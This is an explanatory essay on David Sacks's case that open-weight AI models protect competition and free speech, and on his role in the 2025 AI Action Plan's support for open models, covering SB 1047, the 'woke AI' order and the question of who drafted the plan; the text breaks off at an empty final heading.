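# David Sacks's case for open-weight AI models and the 2025 AI Action Plan

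## Who is David Sacks, and what is an open-weight model?

David Sacks is an American technology investor who advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast about business and politics. As an investor and later as an official, he has argued that AI models that anyone can download protect competition and free speech. People can download a model when its developer publishes the file that holds the model's weights.

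### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A language model is a very large calculation. Software splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns them into numbers and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a probability for each possible next token. The weights are the numbers that the layers multiply by. They start as random values, and during training the developer's computers run the model on trillions of tokens, compare its predictions with the real text and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a hard disk that a student could buy.

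The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers or those of a licensed host, such as a cloud company. Users send text and get text back. Anthropic's Claude models work this way. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for anyone to copy, and the copy is then like any other file on the user's computer.

A hospital can keep patient records private by running a downloaded model on its own computers. The records never reach an outside company, and no provider logs the questions or closes the account. Some models don't even need an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Larger models need expensive hardware. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on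 a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27 percent named computing costs as an obstacle, more than named any other.

The owner can also alter the model. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, can teach it a company's vocabulary or a minority language, or change its tone on political questions. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning too, but they decide what to allow, while someone who holds the weights doesn't have to ask anyone. The owner can also remove safeguards, by leaving out the filters that a provider would run around the model and by training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

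Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, neither a government nor the developer can also remove their copies. They can take down a closed model because one company controls access to it. In June 2026, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models, as Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Businesses that depend on an open-weight model are more secure because it can't be withdrawn, but a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release can't recall it.

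In its strict sense, "open source" requires more than open weights. Programmers use the term for software whose human-readable code anyone may study, change and share. Weights resemble the finished program more than the code, because a person can run and modify them without learning how the developer made them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, published a version for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied that information about its data. Fully open models are rare, though a Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

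Sacks uses "open source" to mean open-weight. In April 2025 he welcomed Meta's Llama 4, saying it put the United States back in the lead in open source, although Meta had published neither the training data nor the full training code, and its licence required the largest technology companies to ask for permission to use it. This looser usage is common in politics and usually harmless, but it matters for claims about bias. Someone who suspects that a developer slanted an open-weight model can retrain it, but cannot read the original training data to find out where the slant came from.

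### Sacks's posts in government

Sacks was PayPal's chief operating officer in its early years. He then founded Yammer, a workplace software company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and started Craft Ventures in 2017. In June 2024 he hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his home in San Francisco. On December 5, 2024, the president-elect named him "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar". In *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* (2024), Trump wrote that Sacks would "safeguard Free Speech online, and steer us away from Big Tech bias and censorship." The announcement discusses free speech in relation to large technology companies, states American leadership as the goal for AI, and doesn't mention open models. But the 2024 Republican platform had already linked free speech to AI, promising to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (McKenzie, *Tech VC to be Trump's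 PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*, 2024).

Sacks's post carried less authority than its title suggests. It was an advisory position that needed no Senate confirmation, and he could neither issue regulations nor direct an agency. He chaired a presidential working group on digital assets, and an executive order of January 2025 made him one of the officials responsible for drafting the AI Action Plan. Otherwise his influence depended on persuading the president. In December 2025, for example, Trump signed an order instructing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Sacks had helped to shape it, but the White House had shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

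Sacks served as a "special government employee", a temporary staff member who may work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The arrangement let him remain a partner at Craft. By September 2025, eight members of Congress suspected that he had exceeded the limit. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), they calculated that an adviser who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached it on July 25. The White House responded to such questions by saying that it counted only the days he did the job, and Craft said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. In late March 2026, fourteen months after starting, Sacks told Bloomberg that he had "used up" his time, as DL News reported in *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*.

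He kept a second post on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside volunteers that makes recommendations but has no power to carry them out. Trump's original announcement had put him at the head of the council, and on March 25, 2026 the White House confirmed him as its co-chair with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The council's membership is unusual. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that almost all of the first thirteen members were current or former technology chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and only one was a university scientist.

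By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily policy work, and Axios identified Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, as the person carrying on his agenda inside the White House. In October Trump gave the title of AI czar to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Sacks continued to speak publicly, and that autumn he opposed AI companies' calls for a government-coordinated slowdown. He described it as a route to regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to burden their rivals. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that two of the three directors of an advocacy group repeating this argument were senior Craft executives. Craft said that it did not fund the group and that its employees may serve on nonprofit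 boards in a personal capacity.

Sacks's own investments drew criticism throughout his time in office. Conflict-of-interest rules normally bar a special government employee from matters that could affect his holdings, but the White House gave Sacks written waivers. The one for crypto is dated March 5, 2025. By then, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, and he kept private stakes worth under 3.8 percent of his investments. For AI, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo, posted that June, under which he was selling holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. In December, Michigan Public reported that he and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics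 scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". *The New York Times* concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role, a finding he denied, as Shontell recounted in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (2025). Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising positions at a real cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict. The crypto waiver, as Warren quoted it, left the final decision to the White House after consultation with that office, which weakens that defence. The number of holdings also doesn't show which AI policy would benefit him most, because a startup that builds products on other companies' models gains from free weights, while one that sells access to its own closed model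 may lose.

### The rules under debate in 2024

When Trump chose Sacks, American officials had spent a year considering whether to restrict downloadable models. President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could give serious help with tasks such as making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The companies had to report their training plans, who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the department wrote a more precise definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the model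 was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a training run with a simple rule: six times the number of weights, times the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

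That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the interim rule did not apply to the most prominent American open-weight model of 2024. A larger successor would have been covered, but Meta could still have published the weights after filing its reports, because the order neither banned release nor required a licence. The questions about protecting weights were a poor fit for open developers, who intended to give the weights away. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as his party's platform had promised.

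The order also asked for a study of open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, delivered in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set indicators of danger and act if the results warranted it, possibly by limiting access to weights. NTIA also credited open weights with reducing a few large developers' control of the market and with letting people use AI without sharing their data. The competition argument therefore had official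 support under a Democratic president before Sacks entered government.

California's legislature came closer to a binding rule. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing any model, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and the state attorney general could have sued them.

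Two provisions mattered for open weights. The first required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which is impossible once strangers hold copies. Wiener amended the bill so that this duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The second kept the original developer responsible for modified versions unless somebody else had spent more than $10 million, and a large amount of computing power, on fine-tuning. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that. Before publishing its weights, a company such as Meta would therefore have had to consider what a hostile user could turn them into. Unlike a closed developer, it would have had no way to monitor that user or cut them off afterwards. Supporters could fairly argue that the burden followed from the risk, and open developers could fairly reply that the same standard of care would weigh more heavily on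 them than on closed rivals.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that thresholds based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. Trump revoked Biden's order less than four months later. After that, neither federal nor California law had a rule aimed at stopping a developer from publishing a model's weights.

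## Why does Sacks say open models protect competition and free speech?

In April 2024, Sacks said on *All-In* that Meta's Llama 3 had brought open models level with the best that OpenAI had released. This was slightly premature, because the largest Llama 3 model then available ranked below the newest version of GPT-4 in blind votes by users, and Meta didn't publish its 405-billion-parameter model until July. But his later arguments still depend on the idea that people can download a model nearly as good as those the leading companies sell.

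### What he said in 2024 and 2025

Two news stories had already raised the issues of bias and control that year. In February, Google's Gemini drew historical figures without regard to their race, including a Black George Washington. The *All-In* hosts discussed the incident at length and, according to Recall, suggested that people might turn to open models instead of biased ones. On February 29, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded. Sacks explained the complaint in All-In's *Elon sues OpenAI, Apple's decline, TikTok ban, Bitcoin $100K*. According to Musk, the founders had set OpenAI up to promote AI as an open-source technology that "no one large tech company would control", and he felt cheated when it became a closed business.

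Sacks was relaying Musk's case there, and he declined to predict who would win. Other investors took sides publicly. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, asked whether his opponents would "open source the Manhattan Project" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). A federal court ruled against Musk in 2026 after a three-week trial described in KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics*.

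Sacks was more guarded in his first weeks in office. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and American technology shares fell sharply. "I'm not gonna take sides in that," Sacks said of open versus closed models, in the episode Speak AI transcribed as *DeepSeek Panic, US vs China, OpenAI $40B*. He thought Silicon Valley was naive to treat the release as a gift, because a company that is behind can use free weights to undercut the leaders. When his co-hosts predicted that open models would turn AI into a cheap commodity, he answered that it was too early to say there was no reward for having the most advanced models.

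By that autumn he openly favoured open models. In All-In's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, from about October 2025, he called himself a big fan of open source because it is "a check on the power of big tech". His fullest statement came in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), a podcast interview posted on November 3 by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI developers. There, as transcribed in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), he described open source as "synonymous with freedom". He said people could run their own models on their own hardware and keep control of their information. He also argued that open models protect competition and free speech.

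### The competition argument

Sacks thinks AI may end up with one or two dominant companies, as search did. Even then, people would still have the weights that developers had released, so he thinks the government should encourage developers to release them.

Sacks worried that the AI market might consolidate, but in the same interview he called it "hyper-competitive", with five large developers repeatedly overtaking one another. He admitted that he didn't know what to do if that number shrank. His comparison with search is only partly apt. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, in part by paying other companies to make it the default. Free search software would not have given a rival those agreements or Google's index of the web. Much of the expense of a language model is in training, and a rival can skip that cost by downloading the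 weights, which hold the result. It still has to pay for chips and find customers, and the largest companies keep their advantage in both.

Whether open models are a real alternative to closed ones depends on how far they trail them. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on a widely used capability index on September 1, 2026, and open models held the next four. The best open model scored three points below the leader at 60 percent of the leader's price, and two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30 percent of that model's price. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. In January 2025, Sacks guessed that people in the industry would place China three to six months behind. Chinese laboratories make most of the leading open models, so China seems to have neither caught up nor fallen further behind since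 then.

The gap varies a great deal by task. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first in a blind comparison of website code. On professional knowledge work, though, Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, in which a difference of *d* points implies that the stronger side wins a share

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

of its contests. For 92 points that comes to about 63 percent. Open models do worse with very long documents. In a test that hid several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41 percent. A company that builds websites can therefore use open weights as a substitute today, while a law firm that reviews thousands of pages at a time might not accept them.

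Open weights also limit prices, because several companies can sell access to the same model. Microsoft was offering its own copy of DeepSeek's R1 less than two weeks after its release. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, but it couldn't stop other hosts from charging less to serve the weights it had already published. Mozilla reports that the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's quality costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier. Part of that fall came from better chips and more efficient software rather than open competition.

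Developers are using open models as an alternative to closed ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers have chosen to shop around, so the figure overstates open models' share of the whole market. Mozilla's survey found that open models reach production, meaning everyday use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who gave up on open models mostly cited the work of running them.

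Seven of those eight models came from China, and that is the main weakness in Sacks's case. Training a leading model is expensive, so a developer needs a reason to give it away. Sacks suggested two reasons for Chinese developers to do so. Open release attracts outside programmers to a project that is trying to catch up, and free software makes a country's hardware more attractive. The first reason no longer applies once a laboratory has caught up, and a government can override the second if it sees more value in secrecy.

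American companies have been no more consistent about releasing open models. Six months after he welcomed Llama 4, Sacks told his co-hosts that many people had found it disappointing and that Meta might abandon open releases. He added that OpenAI's open model was much weaker than the company's best, and he called open models perhaps the only part of the AI industry in which the United States trailed China. However, Mozilla notes that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

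Sacks could answer that nobody can take back the weights already released. That is true, but models age quickly. Mozilla measures capability by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It estimates that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that the best closed model handles tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one does. Suppose every developer stopped releasing weights today and closed models continued at that rate. After a year the ratio would be

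1.74 × 2<sup>12/5.5</sup> ≈ 7.9.

People could still use the old open models for summaries or routine code, but those models would do little to hold down the price of the best closed ones. So Sacks's argument supports encouraging a steady supply of new releases from several developers, which is harder than leaving developers free to publish. In November 2025, he proposed encouraging American open-source projects and named one startup, Reflection, as promising.

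### The free-speech argument

Sacks told Andreessen Horowitz that the biggest risk of AI is closer to what George Orwell described than to *The Terminator*. He expects people to get most of their information through AI. Whoever controls the models could then slant the answers, and officials could do so by pressuring a few companies. Someone who runs an open model at home doesn't get answers through a company that officials could pressure.

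Sacks's example of slanted answers was Google's Gemini, whose images showed that a developer can distort what millions of people see. He connected the images to Biden's executive order and said that they were "not an accident", but he offered no evidence that any official had asked Google for them. Google suspended the generation of images of people within days, after public ridicule. The case is therefore a better example of a company's poor judgement than of state control.

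Sacks cited the Twitter Files, internal documents that Musk gave to journalists after buying Twitter in 2022, as evidence of government pressure. They include messages in which federal officials flagged posts for the company to review. Sacks reads them as proof that the "deep state" worked with social media companies on widespread censorship. The Supreme Court considered similar evidence in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), after two states and several users sued over federal pressure on platforms. The court ruled 6–3 that they could not sue because they hadn't shown that officials' requests had caused the platforms to restrict them. The platforms had often acted on their own judgement. The court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful, so the ruling neither confirms nor refutes Sacks's reading.

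The argument applies whichever party is in power. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which requires the models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explained on a Lawfare podcast that the order covers only what a company sells to the government, not its public models. But a developer might find it simpler to train one model for both. If so, an administration in which Sacks served could influence what the public reads, and downloaded weights would protect people from that too.

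Sacks combines three claims under the word "freedom", and each needs its own defence. The first is that people who hold a model's weights have practical control over what it will discuss. The second is that developers should be free to publish weights. The third is that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech is at stake. A country that never restricted releases could give people the practical control without making it a constitutional right.

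The constitutional claim is also the least useful against a biased company, because the First Amendment restricts only the government and may even protect the company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be its own protected expression. If courts extended that reasoning to AI, a law requiring Google to make Gemini politically neutral could violate Google's rights.

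### Are weights protected speech?

The question would matter if the government tried to stop a developer from publishing. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, said during the interview that Biden officials told him they would ban open-source AI. By his account, they compared it to areas of physics the government classified during the Cold War. Sacks prompted the story and treated it as fact. The Biden administration's published position was milder, because NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

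In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court applied only a moderately strict test because the order targeted what the program did, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

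Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Rozenshtein argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. A programmer can read source code and learn how its author solved a problem, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and no person wrote them; people use them to make a machine work. His opponents can reply that researchers do study weights directly, and that a ban would also affect readers, who have an interest in receiving the model's output.

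Rozenshtein's argument is stronger for rules aimed at dangerous abilities. If a court followed *Corley*, the government could probably restrict a model that helps people build weapons, as long as it showed that it had a serious interest in doing so and didn't restrict much more than it needed to. It would have far more trouble defending a ban on weights because of the opinions a model expresses, which is the case Sacks fears most. The Constitution would probably help him there, but it gives him much less support for a general right to release any model.

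### Chinese models and state censorship

The most widely used open models are Chinese, and they are the strongest test of the free-speech argument. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold the state's political line, so a user who downloads a Chinese model to escape another government's influence may get one shaped by China's government instead.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government body that evaluates AI models, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Some of DeepSeek's censorship happens outside the weights, and downloading a model avoids that part. During the January 2025 episode, Chamath Palihapitiya, one of Sacks's co-hosts, played a clip of a user asking DeepSeek about the hero's job in *1984*, which is to rewrite old news, and then asking which states do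 such things now. The answer named China, then disappeared. Palihapitiya took this as a sign that DeepSeek had trained on another company's model. A simpler explanation is that the service ran a filter, separate from the model, that deleted the answer after the model had written it.

The rest of the censorship is in the weights, and removing it takes more training. The American search company Perplexity did this to R1 in February 2025. Its experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The company collected about 40,000 questions on them in several languages, wrote factual answers and fine-tuned the model on both. In Perplexity's tests, the new version freely answered more than 1,000 sensitive questions and did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity published the retrained weights as R1 1776, so other people could use them without repeating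 the work.

This is good evidence for Sacks, because no outsider could have done the same to a closed model. But the repair was less complete than it looked. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a smaller model in the R1 1776 family resisted censorship at full precision, but some refusals in line with the party's position came back in a compressed copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. People who run models on their own computers often use compressed copies. Perplexity also worked from a list of topics it already knew to be sensitive, so it could have missed a slant nobody had thought to look for.

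### Two firms

Imagine two small publishers that each use AI to read submissions and draft summaries. Every month each one sends a model a billion tokens and gets 200 million back. Firm A buys a closed service at the price the *All-In* hosts quoted for Anthropic's Claude in October 2025, which was $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out. It pays

1,000 × $3 + 200 × $15 = $6,000 a month.

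Firm B runs downloaded weights on its own server. Suppose that the hardware, electricity and staff time cost it $9,000 a month.

Suppose the closed provider now doubles its price. A's bill rises to $12,000, while B's stays the same. But A could pay another company to run an open model for it. At DeepSeek's prices that October, 28 cents for input and 42 cents for output, the same work would cost $364. Palihapitiya said on the same episode that his company had moved much of its work to an open Chinese model because it was so much cheaper, but that each switch takes weeks or months because engineers have to adapt their prompts and tools. If A can accept that delay, it benefits from open weights without owning a server. The possibility that A will switch also gives its provider a reason not to raise the price so much.

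A blocked topic affects the two firms differently. Suppose A's closed provider stops its model from discussing a disputed election. A can complain or leave, but it can't change the model. In mid-2026, one *All-In* host raised a related worry that an employee doing legitimate molecular research might trip a provider's safeguards and get the whole company cut off, according to a transcript on Cockatoo. B has no provider that could do this. But if B's weights came from DeepSeek, the model may refuse to summarise a manuscript about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which A's closed American model handles easily. B can fine-tune the model or download a version someone else has repaired, but it then has to check the answers itself.

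## How far did Sacks shape the AI Action Plan's support for open models?

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, called the plan's support for open models the strongest federal endorsement of them to date. Sacks was one of the plan's three signatories, but another adviser drafted the text. Several of the plan's reasons for supporting open models were circulating in Washington before Sacks took office, and its section on open models doesn't include his free-speech argument.

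### The section on open models

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full text is copied in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives four reasons to encourage open models. Startups can adapt them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data they can't send to an outside company. Academics need weights, and often training data, for rigorous experiments. Open models could also become global standards in parts of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The United States should therefore have leading open models "founded on American values". Under the plan, the decision to release a model remains "fundamentally up to the developer", but the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

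The first of five recommended actions is to improve the financial market for computing power. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, explained in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that a startup that wants a thousand AI chips at a low price often has to commit to them for two or three years. The plan proposes a market like those for commodities. On a spot market, the startup could buy chip time for immediate use. On a forward market, it could agree today on a price for chip time it will need in six months, and a data centre could sell spare capacity in advance.

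The second and third actions would expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. Technology companies would contribute more resources, and the programme would get a lasting operations staff. The fourth action is a new national strategic plan for AI research. Under the fifth, NTIA would bring together interested groups to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Only this last action mentions open models. The others would help a university laboratory studying open weights, but could equally help a startup building a closed model.

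The plan's section on open models provides no new money. Dean Ball, who drafted the plan at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that its actions rely on agencies' existing budgets and legal powers, and that it contains no "shalls", so agencies have no legal duty to carry it out. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower government spending, complained that the plan gave little detail on how officials would design or evaluate its open-model proposals. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that the plan doesn't encourage federal agencies to use open models, although Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, had suggested using government purchasing to build a market for them.

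The plan's section on open models doesn't discuss misuse either. Elsewhere, the plan recommends testing advanced models for national-security risks and investing in biosecurity, but it doesn't connect those measures to the release of weights. A week after the plan was published, Michael Kratsios, who runs OSTP, said the government should evaluate such risks but not let them drive its whole AI strategy, as he believed Biden's officials had done (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). His view explains why risk isn't central to the plan, but not why the section on open models omits misuse, even though developers can't withdraw weights once they've released them.

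### How the plan compares with Sacks's arguments

The line about startups comes closest to Sacks's competition argument, but it is narrower. Sacks wants open models as a check on dominant companies, while the plan describes them as useful to startups that want flexibility. Its open-model section never mentions the possibility of a monopoly. The point about sensitive data resembles his argument that people should control their own information, but he was thinking of individuals and the plan refers to businesses and governments.

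Sacks says little about academic research in his case for open models. But the plan's geostrategic reason for supporting them matches the point he made about American leadership when he welcomed Llama 4, three months before the plan came out.

Free speech has its own section, immediately before the one on open models. It recommends three actions:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology should remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risks.
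- Agencies should buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".
- CAISI should test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which it did for DeepSeek that September.

None of the actions in the free-speech section involves open weights, so someone could support them all and still want all models closed. Sacks argues that people can escape a slanted model by running and retraining their own, whereas the plan has the government deal with slant by choosing what it buys and publishing test results.

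### The "woke AI" order

Trump signed the "woke AI" order, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the day of the launch. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and if a supplier breaks them, the agency can charge it for removing the model. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The order opens with a complaint about the same Gemini images that Sacks uses as his example.

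Ball defended the order in an interview on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He said officials wanted companies to be open about how they handle bias, and did not intend to police what an AI company tells a private citizen or to define truth in every setting. He also said the government had reason to care as a customer, because a future model could undermine a president without anyone noticing.

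The distinction between buying and regulating has some legal support. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but couldn't use it to control what the groups said outside the programme. By the same logic, an agency can specify how its own chatbot should behave, but a contract that also dictated the public version's answers would be much harder to defend.

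The order is compatible with the legal part of Sacks's free-speech case but fits poorly with his warning about official pressure on AI companies. The administration gave its own view of what counts as bias by naming DEI as an example of an ideological dogma, and a later president could keep the contract terms but name a different example. Companies that want federal business would then have a reason to follow each administration's preferences, even in their public models. Agencies could depend less on developers' choices by running open-weight models and retraining them where necessary, but neither the order nor the plan directs them to.

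### Who wrote the plan?

Sacks's formal role is well documented. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, required an action plan within 180 days. Kratsios told CSIS that the order gave the job to him, Sacks and the national security adviser. By July the adviser was Marco Rubio, and all three signed the finished plan.

Sacks was also prominent at the launch, which Goldman (2025) described in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*. *All-In* hosted it with Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Sacks joined his co-hosts on stage as they interviewed guests such as Vice President JD Vance and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The event shows how much access Sacks had, but it is weak evidence about who wrote any particular paragraph of the plan. The remarks Goldman quotes from him are about winning the AI race.

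Accounts differ on who wrote the plan. Goldman credits Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The introduction to Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, says that Krishnan largely developed the plan. The House Science Committee (2026) named OSTP as the lead office. Ball's account is the most detailed and agrees with the committee's. He told Statecraft that OSTP received the lead role within days of the inauguration and that he "held the pen" for most of the process. Whoever held that role chose the wording when two agencies disagreed. Ball has an interest in his reputation as a drafter, but he also described the procedure closely, including which passages he sent to which agencies.

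Ball's dates narrow the period in which Sacks could have influenced the text. Ball said the draft was about 75 percent the same as the published version by late April 2025. Agencies then spent two and a half months negotiating the details, and the other White House offices saw the whole plan roughly a month before its release. Sacks could have asked for changes then, or given instructions earlier. But an argument he first made in the summer would have come when the plan was already mostly written. He made his fullest public case for open models in November, more than three months after publication, so it can't have influenced the plan.

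Sacks had said much less publicly by the end of April. He had relayed Musk's complaint against OpenAI, declined to take sides between open and closed models after DeepSeek's release, and praised Llama 4. He may have said more in private. Ball doesn't mention any advice from Sacks on open models, but he declined to repeat what colleagues had told him in confidence.

Ball didn't need Sacks to persuade him to support open models, either. He had criticised California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because of its effect on open models, and he told Statecraft that he had done most of the research for the plan before joining the White House. In the podcast with Frazier and Rozenshtein, he said the plan left out nothing he deeply cared about. Still, he described White House staff as working within limits set by the president's senior advisers, so an AI adviser hostile to open models could probably have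 tightened those limits.

Krishnan gives the best testimony of Sacks's influence. He told Law Disrupted that he and Sacks were "a big part" of the administration's AI work and arrived with a strong shared worldview, which he summarised in Sacks's phrase about letting Silicon Valley "cook". He also said that SB 1047 would have made open models effectively illegal by exposing chief executives to criminal liability. That overstates the bill, which relied mainly on civil suits by the attorney general. The interview shows that two senior advisers were sympathetic to open models, but Krishnan didn't say in it that Sacks chose the plan's reasons or its five actions.

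DeepSeek provided another motive. Krishnan recalled that White House officials summoned him to explain its model before he had been sworn in. In Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), *The State of American AI Policy*, two Andreessen Horowitz partners credited China's rapid progress with helping to change American policy. This would explain the plan's emphasis on American models becoming global standards.

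The DeepSeek shock could also have led to restrictions. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) also called it surprising. Sacks may have mattered most here, because if officials disagreed about whether to respond to DeepSeek by releasing more models or by guarding them, a supporter who reported to the president would have helped those who favored release. This is an inference from his position, and neither Ball nor Krishnan describes such a dispute.

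OSTP also received more than 10,000 public comments, including one from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI. Lambert co-wrote another for Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, and had private discussions with White House staff. Ball found a small number of the comments extremely useful, but the example he gave was about electricity for data centres. Lambert hadn't expected the action on small businesses.

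The plan's support for open models also built on the Biden administration's work. NTIA's 2024 report, which Fortune (2024) described as the White House coming out in favour of open-source AI, had already made the points about competition and private data. The 2025 plan went further by treating open models as a national asset and leaving out NTIA's proposal to monitor their risks.

On this evidence, Sacks was more a sponsor of the open-model section than its source. He helped lead an administration in which Ball could write it, and he put his name to the result. The free-speech section is closer to his own concerns, but others shared them. The Republican platform had promised AI rooted in free speech, and Ball said he entered the field partly because he feared political bias in AI.

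### What became of the five actions

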